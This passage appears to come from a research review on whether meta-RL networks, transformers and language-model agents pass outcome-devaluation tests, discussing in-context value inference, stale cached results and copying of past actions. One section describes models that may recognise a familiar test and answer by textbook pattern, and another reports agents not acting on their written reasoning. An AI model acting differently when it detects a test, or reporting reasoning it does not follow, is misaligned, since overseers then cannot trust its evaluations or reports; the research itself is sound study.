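*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes another kind of agent, a meta-RL network that can take "mental" actions as well as physical ones. The mental actions would make part of its computation visible. Before buying popcorn, for example, the network can incur a small penalty to query how popcorn tastes, and it receives the answer as its next input. A tester could change that answer and see whether the network makes the query before buying. If it did, and stopped buying, the tester would know that it had used the outcome's value in its choice. However, the network would not need to store that value, because a separate module supplies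 it.

### Values that change without new experience

In a devaluation test, the agent has to lower its estimate of a lever it has not pressed since the outcome lost its value. Wang and colleagues simulated a monkey experiment that contains a simpler version of this problem, in which a left and a right target swapped which one earned juice. Only one target appeared at a time, so the evidence came not from choices but from the dopamine response when a target appeared, which shows whether the animal now expects more or less reward than it did a moment earlier.

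Suppose juice is worth 1 and the two targets appear equally often, so the expected value before a trial is 0.5. If the left side is rewarded, a left target raises the expectation to 1, a prediction error of +0.5, and a right target lowers it to 0, an error of −0.5. Then the reward switches sides, and the monkey discovers this on a left trial. If it has understood the switch, the next right target should produce an error of +0.5, even though the last right target it saw earned nothing. The monkeys' dopamine responses and the frozen network's prediction errors both changed in this direction.

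The network had therefore revised the value of one target using evidence about the other. It could do this because exactly one side was rewarded at any time, so evidence that the left was unrewarded implied that the right was rewarded. This inference did not require learning what either target produced, and the juice never lost its value. In a devaluation test, the agent has to use the fact that a lever produces a token to lower the lever's value when the token becomes worthless.

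Another of the 2018 simulations changed the signal of an outcome's value but not the outcome itself. In the original experiment, rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large reward. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine as food arrived from one lever, the rats chose that lever less, although they still received the food. Wang and colleagues reproduced this with a frozen network that received its prediction error as an input instead of the reward. When they lowered that input after one lever's rewards, the network chose that lever less. This resembles devaluation because the same outcome now seemed worth less. But the signal changed immediately after the network pressed the lever, so a cached value for the lever would be enough to explain the result.

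Mice can make the same kind of inference as the monkeys, and researchers have tested whether this inference depends on changes in the connections between neurons. Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, taught mice that one odour predicted water and another did not. The odours kept these roles for some mice and swapped them in every session for others. The researchers measured how much the mice licked before any water could arrive.

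Practice with swaps made learning much faster. After a swap, Lee and colleagues presented only one of the odours for up to 20 trials, then brought back the other. Mice new to swaps responded to the returning odour as they had before the swap, but experienced mice licked as if its value had changed too.

The direction of the inference depended on what the mice had learned in training. Lee and colleagues trained three groups of mice with two odours whose values changed in opposite directions, together or independently. When one odour lost its reward, the first group expected more from the other odour, the second expected less, and the third group's expectation changed very little.

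A frozen agent could transfer its training in the same way. If exactly one colour was worthless in every training episode, the agent could infer from a worthless red token that blue was valuable. If both colours had always become worthless together, it might conclude from red alone that blue was worthless too, and have no reason to prefer either lever. If it then pressed both levers equally, the cause would be a false belief about blue. Showing the agent both tokens in the exposure phase would correct that belief, if the agent can override what it learned in training.

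### When the connections stop changing

To find out how the mice stored the new values, Lee and colleagues injected the basolateral amygdala with a drug that blocks changes in synapses, the connections between neurons. The drug made mice worse at telling the two odours apart on the first day of training with fixed odours, but it had no effect on mice with long experience of swaps. Silencing the region's neurons impaired both groups, so the experienced mice still needed activity there but no longer seemed to need its synapses to change.

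Simulated networks gave a similar result. Lee and colleagues let the weights change throughout training and froze them only afterwards. Networks trained on swaps could still update their values, while those trained on fixed odours could not.

Synaptic changes in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, also seem to matter mainly while mice are learning how to learn. Blocking these changes slows mice as they learn, over many sessions, to follow a reward that moves between two spouts. Once the mice are experts, blocking the changes has no detectable effect on how the animals adjust from trial to trial.

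These experiments suggest that the two loops of meta-RL have a counterpart in the brain, but the separation is less certain than in a frozen network, where all the weights are known to be fixed. The drugs and light-sensitive proteins block only some kinds of change, in one region at a time, so synapses elsewhere may have changed.

The faster kind of memory was also more fragile. Mice trained on fixed odours still remembered them after eight days without training, but mice trained on swaps had forgotten by the next day which odour was currently rewarded. Even a five-minute pause within a session reduced their performance to chance. In the simulated networks, activity drifted during long pauses, and the values drifted with it.

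The same could happen to a recurrent agent if a tester leaves a long gap between the exposure phase and the return of the levers. The agent might learn that red is worthless, forget this during the gap, and then press left. Its weights would still hold whatever it had learned about red in training.

### What a transformer works out as it reads

A transformer keeps its record of the episode, so this kind of drift is less of a concern. It is harder to determine how the transformer uses that record. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan trained three-layer transformers to find rewards in new environments, then examined how the models found them.

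The transformer read a record of a mostly random walk rather than exploring for itself. Each entry gave a state, an action, the next state and any reward. After the record, the transformer received a query state and had to name the best action there. It was trained to predict the correct action, not to earn rewards.

One set of environments contained five-by-five grids with a reward hidden in one square. The other contained branching mazes with up to 127 positions and a reward at the end of one branch. The frozen transformer received each state as a list of ten numbers, and these lists were new in every environment. It therefore had to learn the current environment from the record, although it could also use general knowledge about grids or mazes.

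On the grids, the agent performed almost as well as possible once the record contained a single reward. When the record showed only a roundabout route, the agent still took the shortest route in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance, often through squares that had never appeared in the record. Standard learners with cached values did worse, even though Fang and Rajan trained them repeatedly on the same records.

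To find out whether the transformer was calculating values, Fang and Rajan tried to read them from its activity at the query. They used a linear decoder, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the network's activations. In these environments, the value of a state under the best policy is

V(s) = γ^d

where d is the number of moves to the reward and γ is a number below 1. On the grids, the decoder recovered this value well, but it did even better when Fang and Rajan replaced the number of moves with the straight-line distance. A square diagonally next to the reward is two moves away, because the agent cannot move diagonally, but its straight-line distance is only 1.41. With γ at 0.8, the two values are 0.64 and 0.73. The transformer's activity was closer to the second, which suggests that it represented where things were and that the apparent values were a by-product.

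In the mazes, the decoder worked only near the reward. It was accurate with γ at 0.4, but those values fall too quickly with distance to guide an agent from far away. The value is 0.010 five moves from the reward and 0.004 six moves away. With γ at 0.8, which would give useful values throughout the maze, the decoder explained at most 53% of the variation. A linear decoder can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, so this is evidence against a simple value signal but doesn't rule out a more complicated one.

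The next possibility was that the transformer planned, working out a path when it had to choose. This would require it to consult the steps between its position and the reward. Fang and Rajan therefore prevented the query from attending to any entry that contained a given state on the path, in one layer at a time, and measured how much worse the transformer's answer became. Blocking the intermediate states made almost no difference, but on the grids, blocking entries close to the query or the reward in the second layer did make the answer worse. A separate measure of how strongly each entry influenced the choice was also high at the two ends of the path and low in between.

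Fang and Rajan conclude that the transformer did much of its computation while reading the record, before it received the query, and stored the results in the record's entries. On their account, it neither followed a gradient of values nor planned a path when it received the query.

On the grids, the transformer appears to have built a map. By the second layer, a decoder could read from an entry the grid position of its state and the direction of the reward. At the query, the transformer compared its position with the reward's and moved roughly towards the reward. People navigate in a similar way. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* reports that they mostly head towards a goal and rely on learned steps only next to a landmark or the goal, and that meta-trained agents behave similarly.

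The mazes required a different strategy. The full maze has only six positions where the best action is to go left or right into a branch, all of them on the path from the entrance to the reward. Almost everywhere else, the best action is to go back towards the entrance, which the transformer did by default. While reading the entries, it appears to have marked those on the path to the reward. At the query, it only needed to find an entry for its current position and check for a mark.

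Fang and Rajan tested this by restricting what the query could attend to in the last layer. The output was as good as before when the query could attend only to entries for the current position that lay on the path to the reward, whether those entries showed a move towards the reward or away from it. The output got worse when only entries off the path were available.

The transformer seems to have linked steps among the entries backwards from the reward, as a planner might, before the query arrived. One could reasonably call this planning in advance, and a tester who looked for planning only at the moment of choice would miss it.

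The results come from the best-performing network for each kind of environment, so other networks may work differently. Some of the main patterns also appeared in a six-layer maze network and in one for mazes where neighbouring states did not look alike. The transformer architecture does not rule out learning from values. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) introduces a new rule for updating value estimates and constructs a transformer that applies the rule as it processes its context. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that a transformer can also carry out established updates that improve a policy. Both papers show what a transformer can compute with suitable weights, whereas Fang and Rajan show what transformers learned to compute from two particular sets of training tasks.

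No outcome lost its value in these environments, because the reward stayed in one place throughout each record. However, Fang and Rajan also tested some records with every reward removed. The transformer's map of positions hardly changed on the grids. It changed more on the mazes, though their branching layout was still visible. The transformer could therefore learn where actions lead without information about which places were worth reaching. An outcome representation also requires learning what an action produces separately from what it is worth, but in these experiments the outcomes were places, and the reward had no identity of its own.

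### Results that go out of date

Storing results in the entries could cause trouble when an outcome loses its value. Fang and Rajan's transformer used causal attention, as most language models do, which means that an entry can draw on earlier entries but not on later ones. In each layer, the activity at entry i has the form

z_i(next layer) = F(z_i, all z_j with j < i)

where z_i is the activity at that entry in the current layer. Suppose the agent first sees a worthless red token at entry 41. The activity at entries 1 to 40 is then the same in every layer as it would have been if red had kept its worth. Nothing that happens later can correct it.

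Fang and Rajan never changed a reward partway through a record, so any implication for devaluation is an inference. While reading the learning phase, the agent might mark each entry for the left lever with "leads to reward", much as the maze transformer marked the path. At the test, it would look up the entries that contain the levers and use their marks. It would not consult the exposure phase, which contained no levers, so it would press left. The agent would in effect have a cached value, stored in its context instead of its weights. Its behavior would look like a habit, even though it had learned everything in the current episode and could still access the information about red.

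The agent could avoid this in two ways. At the test, it could look up in the old entries that the left lever gave red, and then look up what red is now worth. Alternatively, when it reads that red is worthless, it could look up which lever gave red and mark the new entry "left no longer leads to reward". It would then have to rely on that entry at the test and ignore the old ones.

If the agent counted old and new marks equally, the result would depend on how long the learning phase had lasted. Suppose each lever has ten old marks, all worth 1, and three new ones, worth 0 for left and 1 for right. The average is 10 / 13 = 0.77 for left and 1 for right. Under the softmax rule with β at 5, the agent presses left 24% of the time, compared with less than 1% if it used only the new marks. With 100 old marks for each lever, it presses left 46% of the time. A longer learning phase would therefore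 produce what looks like a stronger habit, even though the agent's weights had not changed.

One of Fang and Rajan's results suggests that old entries need not be a serious obstacle. On the grids, the transformer did as well from squares that had appeared in the record only before the first reward as from other squares. Those entries couldn't contain the direction of the reward, which the transformer had not yet found, so it must have combined them with later information. An entry that records a square's position stays accurate when the reward changes, so an agent that stores positions or outcomes should adapt more easily than one that stores which actions were good.

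However, those early entries were only incomplete, whereas after devaluation the old entries would contradict the new ones, and the agent would have to know which came later. Fang and Rajan's transformer had no explicit signal for an entry's position in the record. Causal attention gives some information about order, since later entries can draw on more of the record, but the training tasks did not require this information. Rewards did not move, so an old entry about a reward was as reliable as a recent one.

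A recurrent network doesn't have to keep the old result. The networks that Wang and colleagues used in 2018 store information in memory cells, which change at each step according to

c_t = f_t × c_{t−1} + i_t × g_t

Here c is the content of a cell, g_t is new information, and f_t and i_t are gates between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old content to keep and how much of the new to add. If a cell stores the worth of red as 1, a step with f_t at 0.1 and no new input reduces it to 0.1, erasing the old value. Whether a network does this depends on its training, and the same step can erase something it still needs, such as which lever gives red. The two kinds of agent are therefore likely to fail differently, since a transformer may keep using an old result it should ignore, while a recurrent network may lose a fact it should have kept.

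### When training supplied the relation

In the cases so far, the agent learned the relation between lever and token within the episode. If the relation is stored in the weights instead, work by Lampinen and colleagues suggests that the agent may be unable to use it once red becomes worthless.

One of their experiments separates knowing a relation from being able to use it. They trained a transformer on many codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with others. Some training documents listed a codebook's replacements, and others used them to encode a message. For certain codebooks, some replacements appeared in the lists but never in an encoded message.

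After training, the transformer could recite these replacements, and it could apply them correctly when the list was in its context. But it almost always failed when it had to encode a message with them from memory. When Lampinen and colleagues put a relevant training document back into the context, it succeeded.

An agent in the same position might correctly predict that the left lever gives a red token and still keep pressing it. A tester would be wrong to infer from this that the agent had no outcome representation.

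The navigation experiments come closer to a devaluation test, because the agents had to act. Each maze contained 20 objects. In training, the agents had to find 15 of them, and they passed the other five many times but never had to go to them. Some agents learned from rewards and others by imitating the best routes. Both kinds were much worse at finding those five objects than the other 15, even though their training had also required them to reconstruct what they saw. Putting past experience of the maze into the context helped, but the agents still did far worse than with familiar goals. Using a memory to guide a long series of actions may be harder than using it to answer a question.

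These results depend on Lampinen and colleagues having selected and supplied the relevant experience. An ordinary agent that sees a worthless red token would have to work out for itself that its memories of the left lever now matter. The agents also had to learn how to use what they retrieved. When training contained no examples in which earlier material in a document helped with later material in the same document, retrieval raised success on the hardest tests to only about 12% for reversed facts and 6% for codebooks. Reminding an agent that the left lever gives red tokens may therefore help little if its training never required it to use a reminder.

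Success can also be misleading, because networks without retrieval did fairly well on some of the tests when the answer was strongly associated with the question. For example, a network that has learned that birds have wings may answer correctly that eagles do, because it associates eagles with birds. Similarly, if red tokens and the left lever had appeared together throughout training, showing an agent that red tokens are now worthless might make it avoid the left lever through association alone. A tester could check this by including a second lever that often appeared alongside red tokens in training but never produced them. An agent that chooses levers by what they produce should avoid only the one that gives red tokens.

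## Whether language models combine a changed reward with what they already know

Suppose a language model reads that the left lever gives red tokens and later reads that red tokens are now worthless. To avoid the left lever without trying it again, the model has to combine the two facts.

No full outcome-devaluation test on a language model appears to have been published. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) comes close. It uses pairs of prompts that set the same task and differ only in what success would bring, but it doesn't make any outcome lose its value. Researchers know more about how language models combine pieces of information, which they have studied with puzzles about rooms and families.

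### Rooms and chests

In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) turned experiments on people into written puzzles. The puzzles included both kinds of change from the 2017 experiment with image sequences: new rewards and new connections.

One puzzle describes six rooms. From the lobby, room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, while room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6. The description of the first path ends with "There's a chest in room 5. You open it and there's 10 dollars." The chest in room 6 holds 50 dollars. The model should answer room 2 when asked which room to choose from the lobby to make the most money.

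In the reward-revaluation condition, the story then starts the model in room 3, from which it enters room 5 and finds 100 dollars. Next, it starts in room 4, enters room 6 and finds the same 50 dollars as before. Back in the lobby, it should now choose room 1. In the transition-revaluation condition, the chests keep their contents, but room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. The model should again choose room 1.

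This comes close to an exposure phase, because the model learns of the change partway along each path and doesn't choose in the lobby again until the end. However, the example makes one chest better instead of making the other worthless. A devaluation version would leave the chest in room 5 unchanged and empty the one in room 6. That might be harder for a model that looks for the largest sum in the text and traces it back to the lobby, because the largest sum would still be the 50 dollars removed from room 6. In the original example, this shortcut gives the right answer, since the largest sum is the 100 dollars in room 5.

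Both example changes reverse the correct answer, so a model that switched after any news would get both right. If the value of the chest in room 5 rose to only 20 dollars, the model should stay with room 2.

Momennejad and colleagues used six layouts and also replaced the rooms with people or objects. The table lists average scores for four of the models, where 1 is perfect.

| Condition | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
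|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original choice | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| New rewards | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| New rewards that require a new policy | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| New connections | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

People adjust better to new rewards than to new connections, but these models show no consistent difference. GPT-4 did slightly better with new rewards and Claude 1 did slightly worse, but scores within each condition varied far more than these differences between conditions.

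GPT-4 also did no worse after the rewards changed than on the original choice. The mix of layouts may have differed between conditions, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the change itself caused the errors. The model was already unreliable when it only had to compare two paths. Scores were much lower in the third row, where no model scored above 0.28. That row seems to correspond to the two-drawer example, in which a new reward also changes the best choice later in the sequence.

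Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the small layouts were easier because the text spelled out every path, so after a change the model had to alter only one step. In layouts with dense clusters of rooms, the text gave only single connections, and the model had to join them itself. GPT-4 could list these connections correctly, but when it had to combine them, it invented doors, took needlessly long routes and went in loops. When it had to find the shortest path into a neighbouring cluster, it failed all 30 times at its least random setting and succeeded at most 10% of the time at the others.

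These scores are dated, and even GPT-4 could do better with help. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) tested one of the harder layouts with a planner built from several copies of GPT-4, each with its own job, such as predicting the next room or rejecting impossible moves. On the reward-revaluation puzzles, the planner did better than GPT-4 given no examples, but only about as well as GPT-4 given two solved examples in its prompt. At least some of the original failures therefore came from how the experimenters had prompted the model.

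Solved examples would be a problem in a devaluation test, though, because they show the model how to respond when a reward changes. A current model would very probably solve the six-room puzzle without them, but we couldn't tell from a correct answer whether it had traced the path from the lobby to the chest or recognised a familiar kind of puzzle.

### Reversing four answers after one mistake

In Zeng and Wang's task, the correct answers reversed without warning, and some models used a mistake on one nonsense word to correct their answers to the other three. Devaluation also requires an agent to revise a choice without trying it again.

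In the sessions that showed this inference, accuracy fell to nearly zero on the first trial after a reversal. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models were still applying the old answers, which was reasonable because nothing had yet signalled a change. On the next word, accuracy recovered to about 80% in these sessions, but it averaged only 45% across all the open-weight models' sessions. Among 11 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made the inference more often.

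Zeng and Wang also trained the models to represent the difference between the two sets of answers as the same direction in their activations, whichever word was involved, and did the same for the responses and payments. This training did not reward correct answers, yet the share of sessions with the inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Applying it only to the later layers raised accuracy on the next word by 21 percentage points, compared with 5 for the early layers. The models seem to have relied on a representation of which set of answers was in force that was separate from the words themselves.

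The task is therefore one of latent-state inference. The two sets alternated every 15 to 32 trials, so after a couple of reversals a model had seen both and only had to work out which one applied. The answer that earned money changed while money kept its worth, whereas in a devaluation test the left lever still gives red tokens but their worth changes. The models also learned of the reversal from the task itself, without a separate exposure phase.

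Whatever an open-weight model answered, Zeng and Wang added the correct answer and its payment to the record, so the model never saw a reward disappear. After a reversal, it was responding to a contradiction in the record. For example, it might read that "right" had earned money for a word that had always gone with "left".

The payments could support a real devaluation test, because a correct answer earned $5 for some words and $25 for others. Suppose a notice between trials announced that all the $25 payments were counterfeit. An agent working for money should keep answering correctly when a word earns $5 and have no preference between answers when it earns $25. An agent that knew only which set of answers applied would keep answering all four correctly.

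The open-weight models might do the same for a different reason. They were continuing a text in which every finished line contained the correct answer, so the most likely continuation was the correct answer, whatever it paid. A tester would first have to give the model a reason to choose answers that pay more.

### Splicing two readings together

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, examined how models store facts and when they combine them. They tested 11 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each model read two statements, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", and answered a question about a relationship neither statement gave, such as whether Alice is Carol's grandmother. Other puzzles involved heights, company ranks or genes that activate each other.

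Models with more than about ten billion parameters answered most of these questions correctly, without examples or extra training. They were just as accurate when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they couldn't have been recalling families from training data.

Qin and colleagues used what they call mosaic experiments to find out how the models did this. As a model reads, it produces activations for each word at every layer, and anything it later uses from the statements must come from these activations. The researchers recorded the activations for two texts and made a mosaic by replacing part of one recording with the matching part of the other. They then held the mosaic fixed, asked the model a question, and inferred from its answer what the mosaic contained.

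In the first experiment, one text was about Alice, her daughter Beth and Beth's daughter Carol, and the other described the same relationships between Daisy, Eve and Fiona. Qin and colleagues replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve". If the model had stored Eve's mother as a label on Eve, it should then have answered that her mother was Daisy. Instead, it answered that Eve's mother was Alice and her daughter was Carol, so Eve had taken Beth's place in the family. The model had stored the family structure separately from the names.

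A second experiment showed that the two kinds of information roughly add up:

activation(name, role) ≈ name part + role part

Qin and colleagues took a model's activations for the same name in two roles and subtracted one set from the other. This removed the name and left the difference between the roles. When they added this difference to the activations for one person in another family and subtracted it from those for a second person, the model usually answered as if the two had swapped roles.

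The third experiment matters most for devaluation because it tested when a model combines two facts. The model might combine them as it reads, storing Carol as Alice's granddaughter when it reaches her name. Or it might store only the links from Alice to Beth and from Beth to Carol, and join them when a question requires it.

The two texts now differed only in the first statement, which made Beth Alice's daughter in the first text and her mother in the second. Both continued with "Beth has daughter Carol", so Carol was Alice's granddaughter in the first text and her sister in the second. Qin and colleagues kept the first statement from the first text and took the activations for "has daughter Carol" from the second. A model that had combined the facts while reading should now treat Carol as Alice's sister. A model that had stored only the separate links should join the first text's link between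 Alice and Beth to the second text's link between Beth and Carol, and treat Carol as Alice's granddaughter.

Across the different puzzles, the models mostly gave the answers that links predict, though there were exceptions, most clearly with families. When Qin and colleagues swapped the roles of the two texts, Gemma-3-27B answered some questions as if it had combined the facts while reading, and others about the same mosaic as if it had stored only links. Llama-3.1-70B gave one such exception even in the original arrangement. Its activations at the second "daughter" also depended on both statements, whereas those at "Carol" seemed to depend mainly on the second statement. Both kinds of information may be present, and Qin and colleagues don't know what determines which one a model uses.

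### What links predict for a worthless token

The finding by Qin and colleagues suggests how a language model might pass a devaluation test, although they didn't test actions or rewards. In the learning phase, the model would store a link from the left lever to red and another from red to its worth. When it learned in the exposure phase that red was worthless, it would add a new link from red to zero. When choosing, it would follow the links from the left lever to red and from red to zero, and so press the right lever. This is an outcome model in the sense used earlier, and it should also work when the boxes exchange their contents.

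A model that combines facts as it reads could be left with an outdated conclusion. For example, a transformer might store "leads to reward" for the left lever before it reads that red is worthless.

Changing the order of the phases could show whether a model combines the facts as it reads or when it chooses. If the model learns that red is worthless before it learns which lever gives red, either method can work. If it learns that red is worthless last, as in an ordinary devaluation test, a model that only combines facts in reading order will fail. Success in the first order and failure in the second would suggest that the model combines the facts as it reads, although it might also forget or overlook late information for other reasons.

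Fang and Rajan's small transformers did much of their computation while reading, which seems to conflict with Qin and colleagues' result. The difference may come from how predictable the question was. The small transformers always had to name the best action, so it was useful to prepare the answer in advance. The language models could be asked many different questions about a family, and links are useful for all of them. A language-model agent that has been choosing between two levers for an hour is more like the small transformers, because its next decision is predictable. It may therefore be more likely to store "left is good" than a model that reads about the levers once.

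The family puzzles were also easier in one respect, because their two statements never contradicted each other, whereas the old and new information about red's worth would.

Another experiment by Qin and colleagues shows that a link can work in one direction and fail in the other. They edited a small part of a model's stored information about Alice. The model still gave Beth as Alice's daughter, but now gave Daisy as Beth's mother. A model could similarly output "red" correctly when asked what the left lever gives, and still fail to name the lever that gives red. Such a model might choose well if it went through the levers one by one, but badly if it started from the worthless token and tried to identify the lever to avoid.

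### A test the model may have read about

Unlike a rat, a language model has probably been trained on many descriptions of devaluation, because the experiments have been in textbooks and papers for over forty years. A model that recognises the test may also have learned that a goal-directed animal is supposed to stop pressing.

Momennejad and colleagues tried to rule this out in 2023. Their written puzzles were new, since the original experiments had used images or videos. They also referred GPT-4 to a figure in one of the papers and asked it to explain the experiment and draw the layout, which it couldn't do. They concluded that there was little or no chance that its training data had included their prompts. But a model can fail to reproduce a figure and still have learned from descriptions of the experiment. The check also doesn't cover newer models, which may have trained on the puzzles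 because they have since been online.

If a tester pairs levers and colours at random and invents new names for them, a model that recognises the test still has to work out which lever gives the worthless token. Correct choices across many pairings would therefore be good evidence that it combined the two facts.

A model that recognizes the experiment might not behave the same way elsewhere. It might consider what each lever produces because the prompt looks like a psychology experiment, but not do so in the middle of a long office task. Recognizing the experiment could also lead the model to the wrong answer. If red lost only a little of its worth, the left lever could still be better, but a model that follows the textbook pattern would switch to the right. If the prompt describes thousands of practice presses, a model might keep pressing because textbooks say overtrained rats do.

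### Reasoning between the news and the choice

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning becomes part of the context, so when the model makes its first choice, the context already contains text that the tester didn't put there.

Writing out the links can make them easier to combine. A model that writes "left gives red, and red is worth nothing" has put the two links side by side and no longer needs to join them within a single pass through its layers. Qin and colleagues switched off this kind of reasoning in the models that had it. They suggest that it gives a model more room to follow links and may also change how the model has stored them.

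Prompting the 2023 models to reason helped some but not others. In one CogEval condition, where a new door opened a shortcut to the better chest, the prompt raised GPT-4's score from 0.56 to 1.00 but lowered that of davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, from 0.49 to 0.09.

The timing of the reasoning affects what a devaluation test can show. Suppose the model reads in the exposure phase that red tokens are worthless and immediately writes "so I should avoid the left lever". When the levers return, it can follow that sentence without considering tokens at all. The model has given itself the instruction that a tester must leave out of the announcement. It combined the facts before the levers returned, and its choice now depends on something closer to a cached value in written form. If red tokens later regained their worth, the model could still avoid the left lever because of the old sentence.

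If the question is how the network represents outcomes, it matters whether the model combines the information in text or in its activations. A model that succeeds only when it can write may have no usable connection between the lever and the value of red until it has written one down. The distinction doesn't matter for testing whether the whole agent adapts to the loss of value, because the written reasoning is part of the agent.

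Reasoning can also change what a researcher finds in the activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used decoders to compare an agent's activations before and after it wrote its reasoning. After the reasoning, the activations represented less about the general layout of the agent's surroundings and more about its next action. Similarly, a researcher who looked for the relation between lever and token only at the moment of choice might find a weaker trace of it than a few sentences earlier.

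An agent's written reasoning can't reliably replace such measurements, because agents don't always act on what they write. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports that agents can acknowledge that their instructions lack something they need and still do whatever the context suggests. Similarly, an agent could write that red tokens are worthless and then press the left lever.

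## Why language-model agents can keep repeating an action after its result has changed

The record of past actions in a language-model agent's context can make it more likely to repeat them. The model was trained to continue text, and repeating an established pattern is often a good way to do that. If the record contains eighty presses of the left lever, another press is a likely continuation, regardless of what the lever now produces. The agent could then keep pressing as if from habit, although its weights haven't changed and clearing the context would end the behaviour.

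This kind of copying differs from a cached value, which rises only when reward follows an action. Every press, rewarded or not, gives the agent another example to copy, so an unrewarded press may strengthen copying even though it lowers a cached value.

### Copying and value in one choice

A tester who ignores copying may mistake it for a preference. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, avoid this by fitting a tendency to repeat earlier actions separately from the value a model places on outcomes. A simple version for the two levers adds a second term to the softmax rule:

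P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β × (V(left) − V(right)) + κ × (f(left) − f(right)))))

Here f is the share of earlier presses that went to each lever, and κ is the strength of copying. Suppose β is 5 and 80% of the earlier presses were on the left. Red tokens have become worthless, so the left lever is now worth 0.08 and the right 0.72. Without copying, the agent presses left 4% of the time. With copying, it presses left 20% of the time when κ is 3 and 60% of the time when κ is 6.

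This agent has an outcome model and has correctly updated the worth of red, yet it usually presses the wrong lever. Scoring only its first choice doesn't fix this, because the record already contains many left presses when the test begins. If the agent had pressed both levers equally often, the second term would be zero.

With κ still at 6, the agent presses left almost every time in an episode where blue is the worthless token, and 60% of the time in one where red is. The difference of 0.40 shows that the news affected its choice, but without copying the difference would be 0.94.

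### What the model attends to

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of copying in models' attention, which determines how much each part of the context influences the next word. As a model wrote a reply, it attended unusually strongly to words at about the same position in its earlier replies, as though it were filling in a template. As the context got longer, attention to its own replies grew, while attention to incoming messages, which carry the news about red in a devaluation test, stayed fairly steady.

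Across eight environments, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. Clearing most of the history at intervals raised the score to 68.9. The full history did much less harm to GPT-4o-mini, which scored 64.6 with it and 66.0 with only recent rounds. Shortening the history can also remove misleading information, so these scores alone don't prove that copying caused the difference. A tester couldn't just clear the history, because the agent may have no other way to find out which lever gives red.

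Other experiments have found that models copy both simple choices and reasoning from their context. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a small model that tended to choose the action that appeared most often in its context, even when the context also showed a better one. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning reduced this bias but didn't remove it. According to *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), models in long conversations also stick to their earlier reasoning after new information has made part of it obsolete. An agent that wrote "the left lever is best" during the learning phase could therefore repeat that conclusion as well as the lever press.

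### The same attempts with different rewards

If an agent learns from the rewards in its context, changing them should change its behaviour. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by showing models their past attempts at a task with different rewards attached. Most tasks required writing a short program, and the reward was the share of tests it passed. Others came from ScienceWorld, a text-based game about elementary science.

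Some records gave the true rewards, some gave random ones, and some gave none. In a fourth version, Kwon and colleagues turned the scale upside down, so that the best attempt appeared to be the worst:

flipped reward = highest reward + lowest reward − true reward

In the first experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each programming task and 10 at each science task, with up to ten past attempts in its context. It did better with past attempts in its context than without them, whichever rewards they showed. Flipped rewards lowered its programming scores slightly. Random or missing rewards made no clear difference.

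The model kept adding attempts, so the records in this experiment came to differ in more than their rewards. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every version of the record contained the same five attempts. They tested six models on 60 programming tasks, for 360 task-model pairs. In 213 pairs (59.2%), the record with true rewards worked no better than having no record. In another 133 (36.9%), it worked better than no record, but random or flipped rewards worked at least as well. True rewards beat no record, random rewards and flipped rewards in only 14 pairs (3.9%).

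The last figure may understate the influence of rewards, because a tie counted as no sensitivity to reward, even when the model passed every test whichever rewards it saw. Still, models did better with true rewards in fewer than one in ten of the 147 pairs in which the record helped.

In a third experiment, Kwon and colleagues measured copying directly. They showed Qwen-3.5-9B ten past attempts at a task, had it write 500 new programs under each condition, and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten attempts.

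| What the model saw | Programs that repeated a past attempt |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 16.3% |
| Past attempts without rewards | 34.3% |
| Past attempts with true rewards | 30.5% |
| Past attempts, all marked as failures | about 27% |
| Past attempts with true rewards and an instruction to try something different | about 30% |
| A written summary of what went wrong | about 12% |

The first row is the rate of coincidental matches. Showing the model the attempts more than doubled the match rate, and marking them all as failures reversed less than half of the increase. When the model was given a written summary of its failures, with no programs to copy, the rate fell below the coincidental level.

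The rewards had a small effect on which attempts the model repeated. It repeated its best attempt in 3.0% of programs when the true reward was attached and in 1.6% when that attempt was labelled the worst. It repeated its worst attempt in 2.5% of programs with the true reward and 3.0% with the flipped one. Seeing the worst attempt raised that attempt's log-probability by 0.416 per token, and attaching a reward changed the effect of seeing an attempt by at most 0.058, or about 14% of that amount. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record had a larger effect, raising its repetition rate from 3.0% to 13.2%.

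These scores come from coding and science tasks in which no outcome lost its value. The aim was always to write a working program or complete the science task, and a false label doesn't change whether a program works. A model that can judge code for itself may be right to give the label little weight. But in a devaluation test, the zero beside a red token may be the agent's only evidence that red is worthless. Kwon and colleagues can't tell whether their models failed to understand the rewards or understood them and followed their own preferences. They also didn't test very large models. Their results are a reason to check that an agent has registered a zero, but they don't show how often agents fail a devaluation test.

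### A failure that invites repetition

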